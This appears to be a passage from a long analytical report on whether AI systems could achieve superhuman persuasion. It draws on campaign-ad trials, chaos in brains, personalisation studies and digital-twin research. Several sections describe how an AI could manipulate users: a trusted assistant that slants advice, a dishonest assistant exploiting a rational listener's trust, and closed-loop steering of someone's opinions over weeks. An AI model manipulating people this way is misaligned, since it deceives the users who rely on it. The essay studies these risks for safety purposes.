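Some advertisements work better than others, but Hewitt and colleagues could not identify what makes them better. Research assistants rated the advertisements on features such as tone, emotion and who was speaking. A feature predicted the advertisements' effects consistently across elections in only one of 39 tests. Pushier advertisements made candidates better liked in both sets of 2020 races, but did not reliably change how people said they would vote.

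### Thin tails and thick tails

The last column of the table depends on the *tail* of the distribution, the part far from the average. A bell curve has thin tails, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly. Only about one draw in 3.5 million is more than five standard deviations above average, and a draw more than ten above would practically never occur. In a thick-tailed distribution, extreme values are still rare, but much less so. For example, most messages might have effects of 1 or 2 pp while one in 100,000 has an effect of 40 pp.

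Many thick tails follow a power law, where the chance of exceeding a large value x is proportional to x^(−α). The value of the best of k drafts then grows roughly in proportion to k^(1/α). If α is 3, searching a thousand times as many drafts typically finds one ten times as good. With a bell curve, going from 1,000 drafts to a million increases the best draft's lead over the average by only half.

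Internet companies have found thick tails when testing changes to their products. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence from Facebook, eBay and Microsoft's search engine Bing. At Bing, a few outliers produced a large share of the gains, even though the product was mature. A curve that fits the Bing results has an α of about 1.3, so testing a thousand times as many ideas would make the best one about 200 times as good, if the pattern continued that far.

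Persuasion can't follow such a curve indefinitely, because a message can win over at most its whole audience. The Bing tests also measured changes to a product, which don't have to overcome party loyalty. They do show that rare large successes can occur even when the average result is unremarkable. The shape of the tail also affects how to search. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) finds that the best strategy is to run a few large, precise experiments when the tails are thinner, and quick trials of many ideas when they are very thick.

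The campaign archive doesn't show which kind of tail the distribution of message effects has. Hewitt and colleagues estimated the spread of the effects, and a sample of 617 advertisements would probably not include a one-in-100,000 message anyway. Even if none of the 617 was extraordinary, extraordinary messages could still make up one in 200 of all messages of that sort, since a sample of this size would miss them about 5% of the time. A million such messages might therefore contain 5,000 extraordinary ones or none.

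Past searches were also very small. The average experiment in the archive compared about four advertisements. Each advertisement costs about $15,000 to make and $2.50 per viewer to test. In the article's simulations, a campaign with $5 million does best by spending no more than about 13% of it on testing, which would pay for at most 43 advertisements even if the viewers were free. A language model can write a million drafts for far less than the $15 billion it would cost to make a million advertisements. So the fact that campaigns haven't found an extraordinary message is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

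### The cat and its carrier

For some listeners and targets, there may be no message that would work. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued this in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and even spend his career studying what motivates cats, but he could not talk the cat into the carrier if it didn't want to go. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI on a server would also have to get its way by talking. In a second version, Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly, can use force, but then he is relying on strength rather than intelligence, and the cat has a decent chance of winning.

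The example clearly shows that being able to predict behavior doesn't mean a message exists that would change it. Hawking might know to the second when the cat will bolt and still have no words that would influence it. The example is much weaker as an argument about people. In its reply to the talk, MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that humans routinely act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so text alone can persuade them. A cat responds to tone of voice and perhaps a few familiar sounds, which leaves few possible messages to search. A person can read about a job, a fire or an inheritance and act on it within the hour. MIRI also noted that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier.

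But language lets people defend themselves in ways that cats can't, such as looking up the sender or asking a friend. Cegłowski, who calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person", used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home through Vermont, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight because he was convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. His remedy is to judge some arguments by who is making them. If visitors in strange robes gave him an argument he couldn't refute that a UFO was coming, he would still send them away, because everything else about them suggests a cult.

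A listener who follows this rule can lose every argument and still do nothing, so better arguments won't help the persuader. However, the rule requires the listener to notice a warning sign, such as the robes. An assistant that has been right about train times and tax forms for a year would not make the listener suspicious in the same way.

### Why evolution may have closed the easy routes

Barnes's objection in *Risks from AI persuasion* gives a reason to expect nearly everyone to have defences against manipulation. Our ancestors lived among people who would have gained by manipulating them, and anyone who gave up food or allies to every smooth talker would have left fewer descendants. Natural selection should therefore have removed easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change people's behaviour in a short conversation. Barnes cites some modern evidence for this. Only about 5% of Americans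 switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. MKUltra, the CIA's research programme on mind control, had little success, although Barnes's impression is that the agency ran it rather badly.

Selection would also have favoured better manipulators, as Barnes notes, so the defences only had to keep up with them. Resisting all influence also has a drawback, because someone whom nobody could persuade would have to find out which berries are poisonous without learning from others. Evolution should therefore have made people hard to exploit, but not necessarily impossible.

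Selection also could not have prepared people for things their ancestors never met. Barnes mentions how readily people have seen a person in very weak programs such as the early chatbot ELIZA. A patient, fluent speaker with no body and unlimited time is even further from anything selection could have acted on. The objection is therefore weaker against long relationships with machines than against clever versions of old tricks.

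People join cults and send their savings to fraudsters, so some messages overcome the defences of some listeners. But a fraudster who emails a million people and robs 100 of them has mostly found 100 vulnerable people. Fraud, like the cases of "AI psychosis", is therefore poor evidence that there is a message that would work for a listener and target chosen in advance.

Barnes considers the more extreme evidence of brain injuries that leave people certain that they do not exist, or that impostors have replaced their families. Human brains can evidently hold absurd beliefs with complete conviction. But these beliefs are caused by injuries rather than messages, and an injury produces one of a few typical delusions, not a belief that somebody chose. Barnes suggests that misplaced trust may be close to these delusions and therefore easier to produce than most beliefs, which might be part of how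 cults work. If so, a persuader would do better to change whom the listener trusts before trying to change the listener's other beliefs.

### What a series of messages can add

Cults usually need more than one conversation to win someone over. MIRI similarly replies that Einstein, with enough time, could use rewards to train the cat to walk into the carrier by itself. Barnes argues that a persuader doesn't need to change someone permanently in one conversation, as long as the listener trusts the persuader and comes back before the effect wears off.

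How far repeated conversations can move a listener depends on how quickly the effect fades. Suppose each conversation moves a listener 4 points towards a belief, and a fraction r of the total movement survives until the next conversation. The total then approaches 4/(1 − r) points, which is 16 if 75% survives and 80 if 95% survives. The real total would probably be lower, since the people who are easiest to move tend to move first and the rest may become more resistant.

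Evidence from single conversations gives less support to the idea that persuasion builds up steadily. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to report their belief after every message from an AI persuader. Of the 84 people whose belief paths they grouped, 44 barely moved. The other 40 shifted substantially early on and then partly drifted back. Most of these conversations lasted only four turns, so they can't show what a year of daily contact would do.

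For the perfectly rational judge, a series of messages doesn't change the limit, because the whole series counts as one long report. But the limit applies to the average over all the senders she might face, so an individual sender can exceed it. Suppose 99% of AI assistants always report the truth about some claim, and 1% always report that it is true. A rational listener who gives the claim a 30% chance, and cannot tell the assistants apart, becomes 98% sure when her assistant confirms it. Since the dishonest assistants always confirm the claim, they always convince her, even when it is false.

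If she gives a claim one chance in a thousand of being true, the same confirmation leaves her only 9% sure of it. But if only one assistant in 10,000 is dishonest, she becomes 91% sure of that claim. A dishonest assistant can therefore get a rational person to believe stranger falsehoods when assistants in general are more reliable.

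## Whether an individual mind can be predicted

Even if some message would persuade a particular listener, the system still has to find it, and might fail no matter how capable it is. Her brain may amplify disturbances too small to measure. The system may know nothing about her history or mood. She may also find out what the system expects her to do and do something else.

### How chaos limits foresight

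A process is *chaotic* if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the present state with an error of δ₀, and the error doubles every T seconds. After t seconds the forecast is off by

δ(t) = δ₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it lasts for

t = T × log₂(Δ/δ₀)

Better measurement extends a forecast very little, because forecast time grows only with the logarithm of precision. Errors in predicting brain activity during an epileptic seizure double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Even at the slower rate, measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about five seconds of foresight, the time errors take to double ten times. Measuring a million times more precisely would add about ten seconds.

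In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post introducing an AI Impacts investigation, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what any intelligence, however great, can predict. Their main example is the weather. Simulations of the atmosphere predict the next few days fairly well, but after about ten days they are less accurate than historical averages for the same place. A more intelligent forecaster could push this limit back a little but not remove it, because quantum effects guarantee some uncertainty in every measurement, and chaos can make that uncertainty matter surprisingly soon.

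Brains are harder to study than weather. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects experiments at every scale from single neurons upwards, and finds both chaotic and orderly behaviour at nearly all of them. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second the response repeats only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen it becomes chaotic. For the whole brain, researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings from the scalp normally show chaos or just noise, though the chaos is clear during a seizure.

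AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to manipulation. A superintelligence might search for effective prompts by testing them on an emulation of someone's brain. But where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. The superintelligence would then have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as human persuaders do, and the limit on persuasion might be fairly low. Heninger and Johnson similarly infer that unpredictable behaviour would make it harder to gain precise, long-term control over someone. The investigation proposes, but does not carry out, a check of this against the most effective brainwashing that people have managed. The CIA's poor results with MKUltra give the inference only weak support.

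The inference from unpredictable neurons to unpredictable decisions is doubtful. We can predict that a kettle will boil without predicting the path of each molecule in it. Similarly, a persuader wants to know whether the listener will sign, and many patterns of firing neurons may lead to the same decision. AI Impacts itself says it is clearly false that all human behaviour is unpredictable in the long run.

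Surveys test this more directly. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 Americans the same questions about politics, religion and family twice, two weeks apart. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. If chaos had shuffled the answers among them, they would have matched at most about 59% of the time, the average share who gave the most common answer. So most of these attitudes last at least two weeks despite whatever chaos there is in the brain.

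Chaos should matter most when someone is close to undecided, since a small disturbance could then change the decision. These are often the people a persuader most wants to reach. A system could measure exactly how undecided such a person is and still be able to predict only the probability of each choice.

### Facts that never reach the system

Ordinary ignorance is probably a bigger obstacle than chaos. Suppose the car dealer's model correctly shows that talking about brakes works well on anxious parents. But one anxious mother walks out when he mentions them, because her sister died in a car whose brakes failed. Anyone who knew about her sister could have predicted this.

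Under the best-of-k formula, such ignorance reduces the gain from search, but more slowly than one might expect. Suppose a share h of the variance in how well different drafts would work on this listener depends on facts the system cannot observe. Under the formula's assumptions, the correlation ρ between the system's scores and the true effects is then at most √(1 − h). If half the variance is hidden, the system can still get up to 71% of the gain that a perfect predictor would get. If nine-tenths is hidden, it can still get up to 32%.

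A system that sends a single message can use only what it already knows. In a long relationship it can ask questions, and people tell a familiar assistant a lot without being asked. The mother may mention her sister in March while planning a family reunion, long before she needs a car. But more talk doesn't uncover everything. When Park and colleagues gave a model two-hour interviews and had it predict the same people's survey answers, it was right 69.4% of the time, and still right 67.1% of the time with a random 80% of each transcript removed. Most of the useful information is therefore repeated or comes out quickly, and another hour of similar talk would probably add little. People can also withhold things or lie.

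### The listener who does the opposite

Philosophers have argued that some people would be unpredictable even to someone who knew everything about them. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person who wants to escape prediction and knows everything the predictor knows. This person repeats the predictor's calculation, sees the answer and does something else. The argument doesn't depend on chance in physics.

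In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson objected that Scriven had assumed that both the predictor and the person being predicted have time to finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other's calculation will produce, so the longer one calculation is, the longer the other takes. Either of them could finish with enough of a head start, but it does not follow that both could. A person facing a much faster machine would presumably run out of time.

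A simpler version needs no race. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers a device built to act against any prediction revealed to it. For example, if a lamp is wired to shine red when someone types "green" and green when someone types "red", nobody can correctly tell it which colour it will shine. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, accordingly distinguish an observer outside the universe, who could in principle predict everything in a deterministic one, from a predictor that is part of the universe. An AI talking to a listener is part of the universe, and what it tells her changes what she does.

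But the lamp falsifies only the predictions it receives. Someone who types "green" but privately predicts "red" will be right every time, and a manipulator has every reason to keep its prediction private. The system estimates P(y | do(m), x), the chance of the response *given* the message, and the message already includes any announced prediction. A teenager who refuses whatever his father recommends is therefore easy to steer, since his father only has to recommend the opposite of the choice he wants his son to make.

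Defiance protects a listener who can tell what the persuader really wants. The purpose of an advertisement is obvious, but the purpose of a single piece of advice may not be. Over several months, a listener has more chances to notice that an assistant's advice on unrelated subjects keeps favouring the same company. She could also decide by tossing a coin, so that no system could predict her choice more than half the time. But if she would otherwise almost certainly have refused, the coin greatly improves the manipulator's chances.

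### Steering without a long forecast

The obstacles described so far are most serious for a system that must predict in detail what one person will do. A manipulator may succeed with less detailed predictions.

Statistics can remain predictable when single events aren't. No forecaster can tell whether it will rain on a particular day in March two years from now, but anyone with the records can estimate how often it rains in March. A company sending one message to a million people needs only this kind of forecast, because it wants to persuade as many of them as possible. With a single listener, a statistical forecast can still show that one draft has a 30% chance of persuading them and another 20%, which is enough to choose between the drafts but not to know whether the better one will work. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable, but point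 out that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. This is a greater problem in a long relationship than for one message, because a model of how someone responds in January may be wrong by June, after a divorce or a new job.

With closed-loop steering, a system repeatedly observes the person and corrects its course, so it doesn't need to predict as far ahead. Suppose a system wants to move someone's opinion along a planned path, and any departure from the path doubles every week. If the opinion starts 1 point off and nobody intervenes, the formula gives an error of 1,024 points after ten weeks, which on a 100-point scale means only that the original plan is useless. If the system brings the error back to 1 point every week, the error never exceeds 2 points. The system can therefore rely on a new one-week forecast each week instead of a single ten-week forecast.

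AI Impacts agrees that people might be controllable without being predictable, but only if the controller can correct errors faster than they grow and can act on the same kind of thing that causes them. Weather control by cloud seeding, for example, would need daily adjustments. Complete control of a brain would need corrections more than once a second, some of them at the scale of atoms inside the skull, which no chatbot can make.

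An assistant that only has to keep its user's trust has an easier job. Trust usually changes over days, and a wrong answer or a news story is more likely to disturb it than the motion of an atom. The assistant can respond to mistakes and news. AI Impacts also allows that, if microscopic disturbances average out at some scale in the brain, the ones that matter come from the environment, which an outside actor may be able to influence.

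Some critics of the chaos argument even argue that chaos helps the controller, because a system that amplifies small disturbances also amplifies small pushes. That is true for a controller who knows the system's state precisely and stays in contact with it. After contact ends, the system also amplifies other influences, such as those of a listener's husband and colleagues, who may see her every day.

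Closed-loop steering helps only with a listener who keeps coming back, because the system can use a response to correct later messages but not the one already sent.

A manipulator can also choose situations in which people are predictable. AI Impacts uses pinball as an example of a game in which skill is limited, because nobody can plan a shot beyond the first few bounces. But a good player can aim away from the most chaotic parts of the board. Brain activity is also less chaotic in some situations than in others. In one experiment, the smell-processing neurons of rabbits fired chaotically until the rabbits met a smell they had learned, and then settled into a regular pattern. Similarly, a fraudster can time a fake invoice to arrive on the day a company usually pays its bills, so that a clerk who would argue with a stranger on the phone pays it out of habit.

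The invoice works as a single message. In a long relationship, a system could also create the habit, such as by getting someone used to asking it before every purchase. But relying on habit limits what the manipulator can aim at. The executive of an AI company may approve small expenses without reading them, but nobody can make handing over the company part of that routine. Choosing the situation therefore supports the weak conclusion much better than the strong one, which has to cover decisions that people stop and think about.

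### Crowds, individuals and the ceiling

People disagree about whether superhuman persuasion has more room to improve on individuals or on crowds. One sceptic argued that all persuasion has a low ceiling because it is noisy, noting that salespeople succeed mostly by finding the right customers and making many attempts, and that famous politicians seldom rise to power more than once or twice. An opponent accepted this for crowds but not for individuals. On this view, a few broad facts about a crowd may determine almost all of its response, so experienced campaigners could already be close to the best shared message. An individual, however, leaves far more data online than any campaigner could use, and has inconsistent preferences that a persuader could exploit. Another commenter imagined a politician who spends fifteen minutes alone with each voter and keeps bringing up, unprompted, whatever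 that voter already believes. AI Impacts leans the other way, because chaos makes individuals unpredictable.

Both sides can be right, because tailoring messages to individuals could have a large benefit in principle but be hard to do well. With perfect knowledge of how each person would respond, tailoring can never do worse than sending everyone the same message, since the system could always choose that message for everybody. Suppose half of all listeners would move 10 percentage points (pp) after message A and 2 pp after message B, and the other half would do the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves them 6 pp on average, while perfect tailoring moves them 10 pp. But a system that identifies a listener's half correctly only 60% of the time gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 pp, and one that guesses at random gets 6 pp, the same as a shared message.

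A message's total effect also depends on how many people see it, and a sender can reach more people without knowing anything about them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has concentrated on the effect per person and neglected the size of the audience.

### Trials of personalised messages

*Personalisation* means fitting a message to what is known about one listener. If knowing the individual helps a great deal, personalised messages should be more persuasive than generic ones in experiments. In an early test, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were significantly more influential than ChatGPT's non-personalised messages.

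Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known test in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They recruited 900 people for 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

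Participants whose opponent was GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with the opponent's side than those who faced a human without the data. Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that GPT-4 came out ahead in 64.4% of comparisons that were not ties. The odds were 21.9% higher for GPT-4 without the data and 15.7% lower for humans with it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

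The 81.2% therefore combines the effects of two changes, replacing a person with GPT-4 and adding the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of personalisation, an increase in the odds of about 49% (1.812/1.219). The original article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that result to a calculation error. The corrected increase is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), so the data are compatible both with no benefit and with odds more than twice as high. They now write that the comparison cannot establish an advantage from personalisation.

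A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still gave the larger figure, 81.2%, as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and cited a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

There is no consensus that personalising messages makes them more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalised its messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which surveys later work, reports that large studies have found little benefit from personalisation over a strong generic prompt. A large British study from 2025 found that personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points. In an experiment on a Reddit debating forum, personalised AI comments changed the original poster's mind 18% of the time, compared with 17% for generic AI comments.

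Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic appeals for donations with personalised ones and with ones fitted to the wrong sort of person. The personalised appeals raised more money than the generic ones in one of its two studies, but the wrongly fitted appeals did worse than the generic ones in both. So a system with a poor model of its listener may do better to use a generic appeal. This is especially so when it can send only one message, since the listener can't correct a wrong guess about her as she could in a conversation.

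These trials mostly gave the model very little information about each person. An assistant learns much more than six demographic facts about a user in a year, and may learn, for example, that the user's sister died. A small gain from such limited data doesn't show that deeper knowledge would be useless.

### Digital twins of real people

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that is given detailed information about one real person and answers questions as that person would. Twins are about as close as anyone has come to a listener model of an individual, and researchers can check a twin's answers against the person's own.

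Early results were promising. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built digital twins of over 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins scored 71.7% for accuracy on questions they had not seen, about 88% of what the people themselves scored when their answers were compared with ones they had given earlier.

In a revised version of their study, Park and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to compare several kinds of twin. Given only demographic facts, the model matched the person's actual survey answer 60.4% of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common answer. Given the interview and other survey answers, it was right 72.8% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, but a predictor could do better than that, because both of a person's answers contain some randomness. If all the questions were yes-or-no and equally unstable,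 a predictor that always gave each person's usual answer would be right about 88% of the time.

Detailed knowledge did not help, however, in economic games where participants decided how far to trust or share with others, using real money. The twins with the richest information were no more accurate than those with demographics alone, or than a guess of the average choice. Their predictions made people look more like rational money-maximisers than they were.

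Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article, and gave the twins the same tasks. They measured accuracy by distance, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The full twins averaged 0.748 and demographic twins 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

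| Test | Demographics only | Detailed information | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, share correct (Park and colleagues) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits, correlation (Park and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Economic games, average error on a 0–1 scale (Park and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| New studies, accuracy by distance (Peng and colleagues) | 0.746 | 0.748 | not reported |
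| New studies, correlation (Peng and colleagues) | 0.145 | 0.197 | not reported |

In the new studies, detailed information did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, and full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly. Still, the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. Newer base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not fix this, and the best configuration reached 0.23.

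The two projects' results probably differ in large part because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues report that participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews, and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Someone who has talked for two hours about family and faith has already partly answered many questions on those subjects. Peng and colleagues mostly asked how people would react to something new, which is closer to what a persuader needs to know.

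*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) predicted personality from people's writing and found that low average error often didn't show insight into individuals, because many models just kept their predictions close to what is typical. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy about average effects separately from accuracy about individuals in 12 behavioural experiments. In a test of framing, the kind of effect that the surgeon used, the digital twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 in people). But among people who had seen the same version, the correlation between their responses and their twins' was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no indication of who would score higher or lower than others. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

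These correlations measure how well the twins rank people on one question, while best-of-k selection needs to rank messages for one person. A twin with a correlation of 0.2 is more useful for deciding whom to approach than what to say to them. Picking the highest scorer out of a thousand people would on average find someone about 0.65 standard deviations more receptive than average (0.2 × 3.24). That helps a fraudster who can choose the victims, but not one who has to persuade a particular executive.

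*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the choice of message. It used ratings from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, who each judged ten messages about quitting. The twins, language models given a smoker's profile and seven of the ratings, predicted the other three on a five-point scale. The best twins were exactly right 45% to 49% of the time, depending on what the smoker was rating. Models without the earlier ratings were right at most 39% of the time.

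Seven reactions to earlier messages therefore gave the model information that a profile did not, and an assistant in a long relationship would collect thousands. But part of the improvement may come from learning that some people rate everything highly, which makes predictions more accurate without helping to choose between two messages for the same person. The smokers also rated only how helpful a message seemed, and nobody checked whether it made them smoke less.

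### When people respond alike

The small gains from personalisation have two possible explanations. People may respond to messages in much the same way, which leaves little to gain from telling them apart, or they may differ a lot in ways current models can't detect. Salvi and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether groups respond differently enough for targeting to work.

Suppose a draft's effect on a listener is the sum of a part that is the same for everyone and a part that depends on how well the draft suits that listener. The shared part has a standard deviation of 2 pp between drafts. A system that predicts only the shared part, but predicts it perfectly, gains 2 × 1.63 = 3.26 pp by choosing the best of 12 drafts. If the individual part has a standard deviation of 0.5 pp, the total standard deviation is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06 pp, and a system that predicts both parts perfectly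 gains 3.36 pp, only 0.10 pp more. If the individual part varies as much as the shared part, predicting both gains 4.61 pp, which is 1.35 pp more than predicting the shared part alone.

When people respond alike, personalising a message adds little, and being hard to predict offers little protection, because the system can learn what works from other people and use it on a listener it knows nothing about. Chaos in her brain and unknown facts about her past would reduce its persuasive effect by a tenth of a percentage point.

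If people differ a lot in what persuades them, being hard to predict protects them now, and a better model of the listener would remove some of that protection. The trials can't settle whether people differ that much, because the average gain from personalising would be small either if they differed little or if models couldn't predict their differences. Wrongly personalised appeals failed, which suggests that people do differ, at least in what puts them off. The weak twin correlations show that models would often miss such differences. Han and colleagues got a gain from using seven earlier ratings, which suggests that models may miss less when given someone's earlier reactions.

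## Predicting what people say versus predicting what changes their minds

Most digital twins predict what a person will say. A persuader needs to predict how a message would change what the person says, compared with another message or no message. A model can be good at predicting answers and still be useless for choosing between messages.

Suppose a town is about to vote on a tram line, and a model predicts each resident's support, on a scale from 0 to 100, to within 3 points. The campaign has two leaflets. The one about traffic would raise support by 2 points and the one about clean air by 1, so a resident who starts at 60 would end at 62 or 61. The model predicts 61 after the traffic leaflet and 63 after the clean-air leaflet. Both predictions are within 2 points of the correct value, but they rank the leaflets in the wrong order. If the model makes the same errors for every resident,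 a campaign that relies on it will send the worse leaflet to the whole town.

A much cruder model could choose correctly. If it puts every resident 20 points too low whichever leaflet they read, the mistakes cancel out when it compares the leaflets. In general,

error in the predicted effect = error with the message − error without it

The usual accuracy scores depend very little on this difference. If residents' support has a standard deviation of 25 points and the leaflets' effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, the choice of leaflet accounts for 1/(25² + 1²), or about 0.16%, of the variation in support. A model could therefore explain 99.8% of the variation without data on which leaflet each resident read.

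### Observing a message and sending one

In ordinary records, it is hard to separate the effect of a message from the reasons people had for sending it. If a bank apologises mainly to customers who have complained, its records may show that customers who get an apology often leave, even if the apologies persuaded some of them to stay.

The text that language models learn from is mostly like the bank's records, because people choose what to say to whom. The online writer nicholaskees has argued that models learn from text how to predict but not how to intervene. But the text also includes reports of randomised experiments and plenty of advice about what to say to an angry customer. A model has probably learned something about how messages affect people, though only experiments can show how much.

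A search adds another difficulty, because it may propose messages that nobody has ever sent. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) explains how a model can fit the available data perfectly and still fail in a new situation. In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. Suppose people with $20 to divide give away between $6 and $9. A language model instructed to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 would match them, but the instruction makes no sense with only $5 to divide. The instruction to be "self-interested but fair" might work in both games. Data from the $20 game can't show which instruction is better, even if some of the data are held back from training for testing.

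Manning and Horton did get a model to predict what people do in new situations. They defined a family of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. They based the model's instructions on a theory of how many steps ahead players think. In the average game, the model assigned 1.54 times as much probability to what people actually did as the same model without those instructions, and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theoretic prediction. The result should hold across the whole family because they drew the games at random.

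A persuader can't rely on this guarantee, because a search sends the message with the highest score instead of one drawn at random.

### Language models as forecasters of experiments

Early attempts to forecast experiments with language models still went well. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They gave GPT-4 the materials from each condition, had it simulate the responses of such samples, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and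 119,330 participants. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorized those results.

A correlation of 0.85 means GPT-4 put the effects in roughly the right order, but their sizes could still be wrong. A model that doubled every effect would still have a perfect correlation of 1. The exaggeration wouldn't hurt a persuader who only wants the best draft, since doubling every score leaves the order unchanged.

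The mixture of experiments is a bigger problem for the persuader, because effects probably vary more across 70 different experiments than across several drafts of one appeal. If the drafts' effects vary only a third as much and GPT-4's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls from 0.85 to about 0.47. By the best-of-k formula, the persuader would still get nearly half the gain that a perfect predictor would give.

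Survey experiments record only what people say. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, studied field experiments, which measure what people do in their normal surroundings. They used a language model to extract 1,261 conclusions from 276 experiments in leading economics journals and write two false versions of each. For example, if housing vouchers had reduced employment, the false versions were that vouchers increased it and that they had no effect. GPT-4o read a description of each experiment and picked the true conclusion 78% of the time, versus 76% for GPT-4 Turbo and 68% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Accuracy was highest on papers from 2024, which GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen in training.

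This test covered only the direction of an effect. Chen and colleagues removed any effect sizes from the conclusions, so "increases income by 30%" became "increases income". A charity choosing between two appeals usually knows that both will bring in money and wants to know which will bring in more.

The errors were also very consistent. Across 20 attempts at each question, the model almost always got the same 71% of conclusions right and the same 18% wrong, so averaging more of its answers would not have helped. Chen and colleagues link the errors to subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But in the most accurate set-up, a conclusion's subject and tone explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, so a persuader could hardly use them to tell which predictions to distrust.

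### Lifelike answers and wrong effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether simulations that give more lifelike answers also predict the effects of interventions correctly. Li and Ji used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, who received one of 11 short interventions about climate change or none. One intervention told people how many climate scientists agree, and another had them write a letter as their future selves. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and effort on a task that could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji gave three small language models each participant's profile and the text of the intervention, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones.

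On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers missed the real ones by 24 to 26 points on average, close to the 23 to 24 points for ordinary statistical regressions. The models were much worse than the regressions at predicting the effects of the interventions, with errors of about 9 points compared with just over 4. Even the most effective group of campaign advertisements in the Swayable archive had an average effect of only 2.3 percentage points, so an error of 9 points could easily hide differences between messages.

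Some of the error comes from the human data. With 62 countries and 12 groups in each, there were only about 80 people per group. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would throw off a measured effect by about 3 points on average. So the regressions probably scored close to the best possible, and most of the language models' additional error came from the models themselves.

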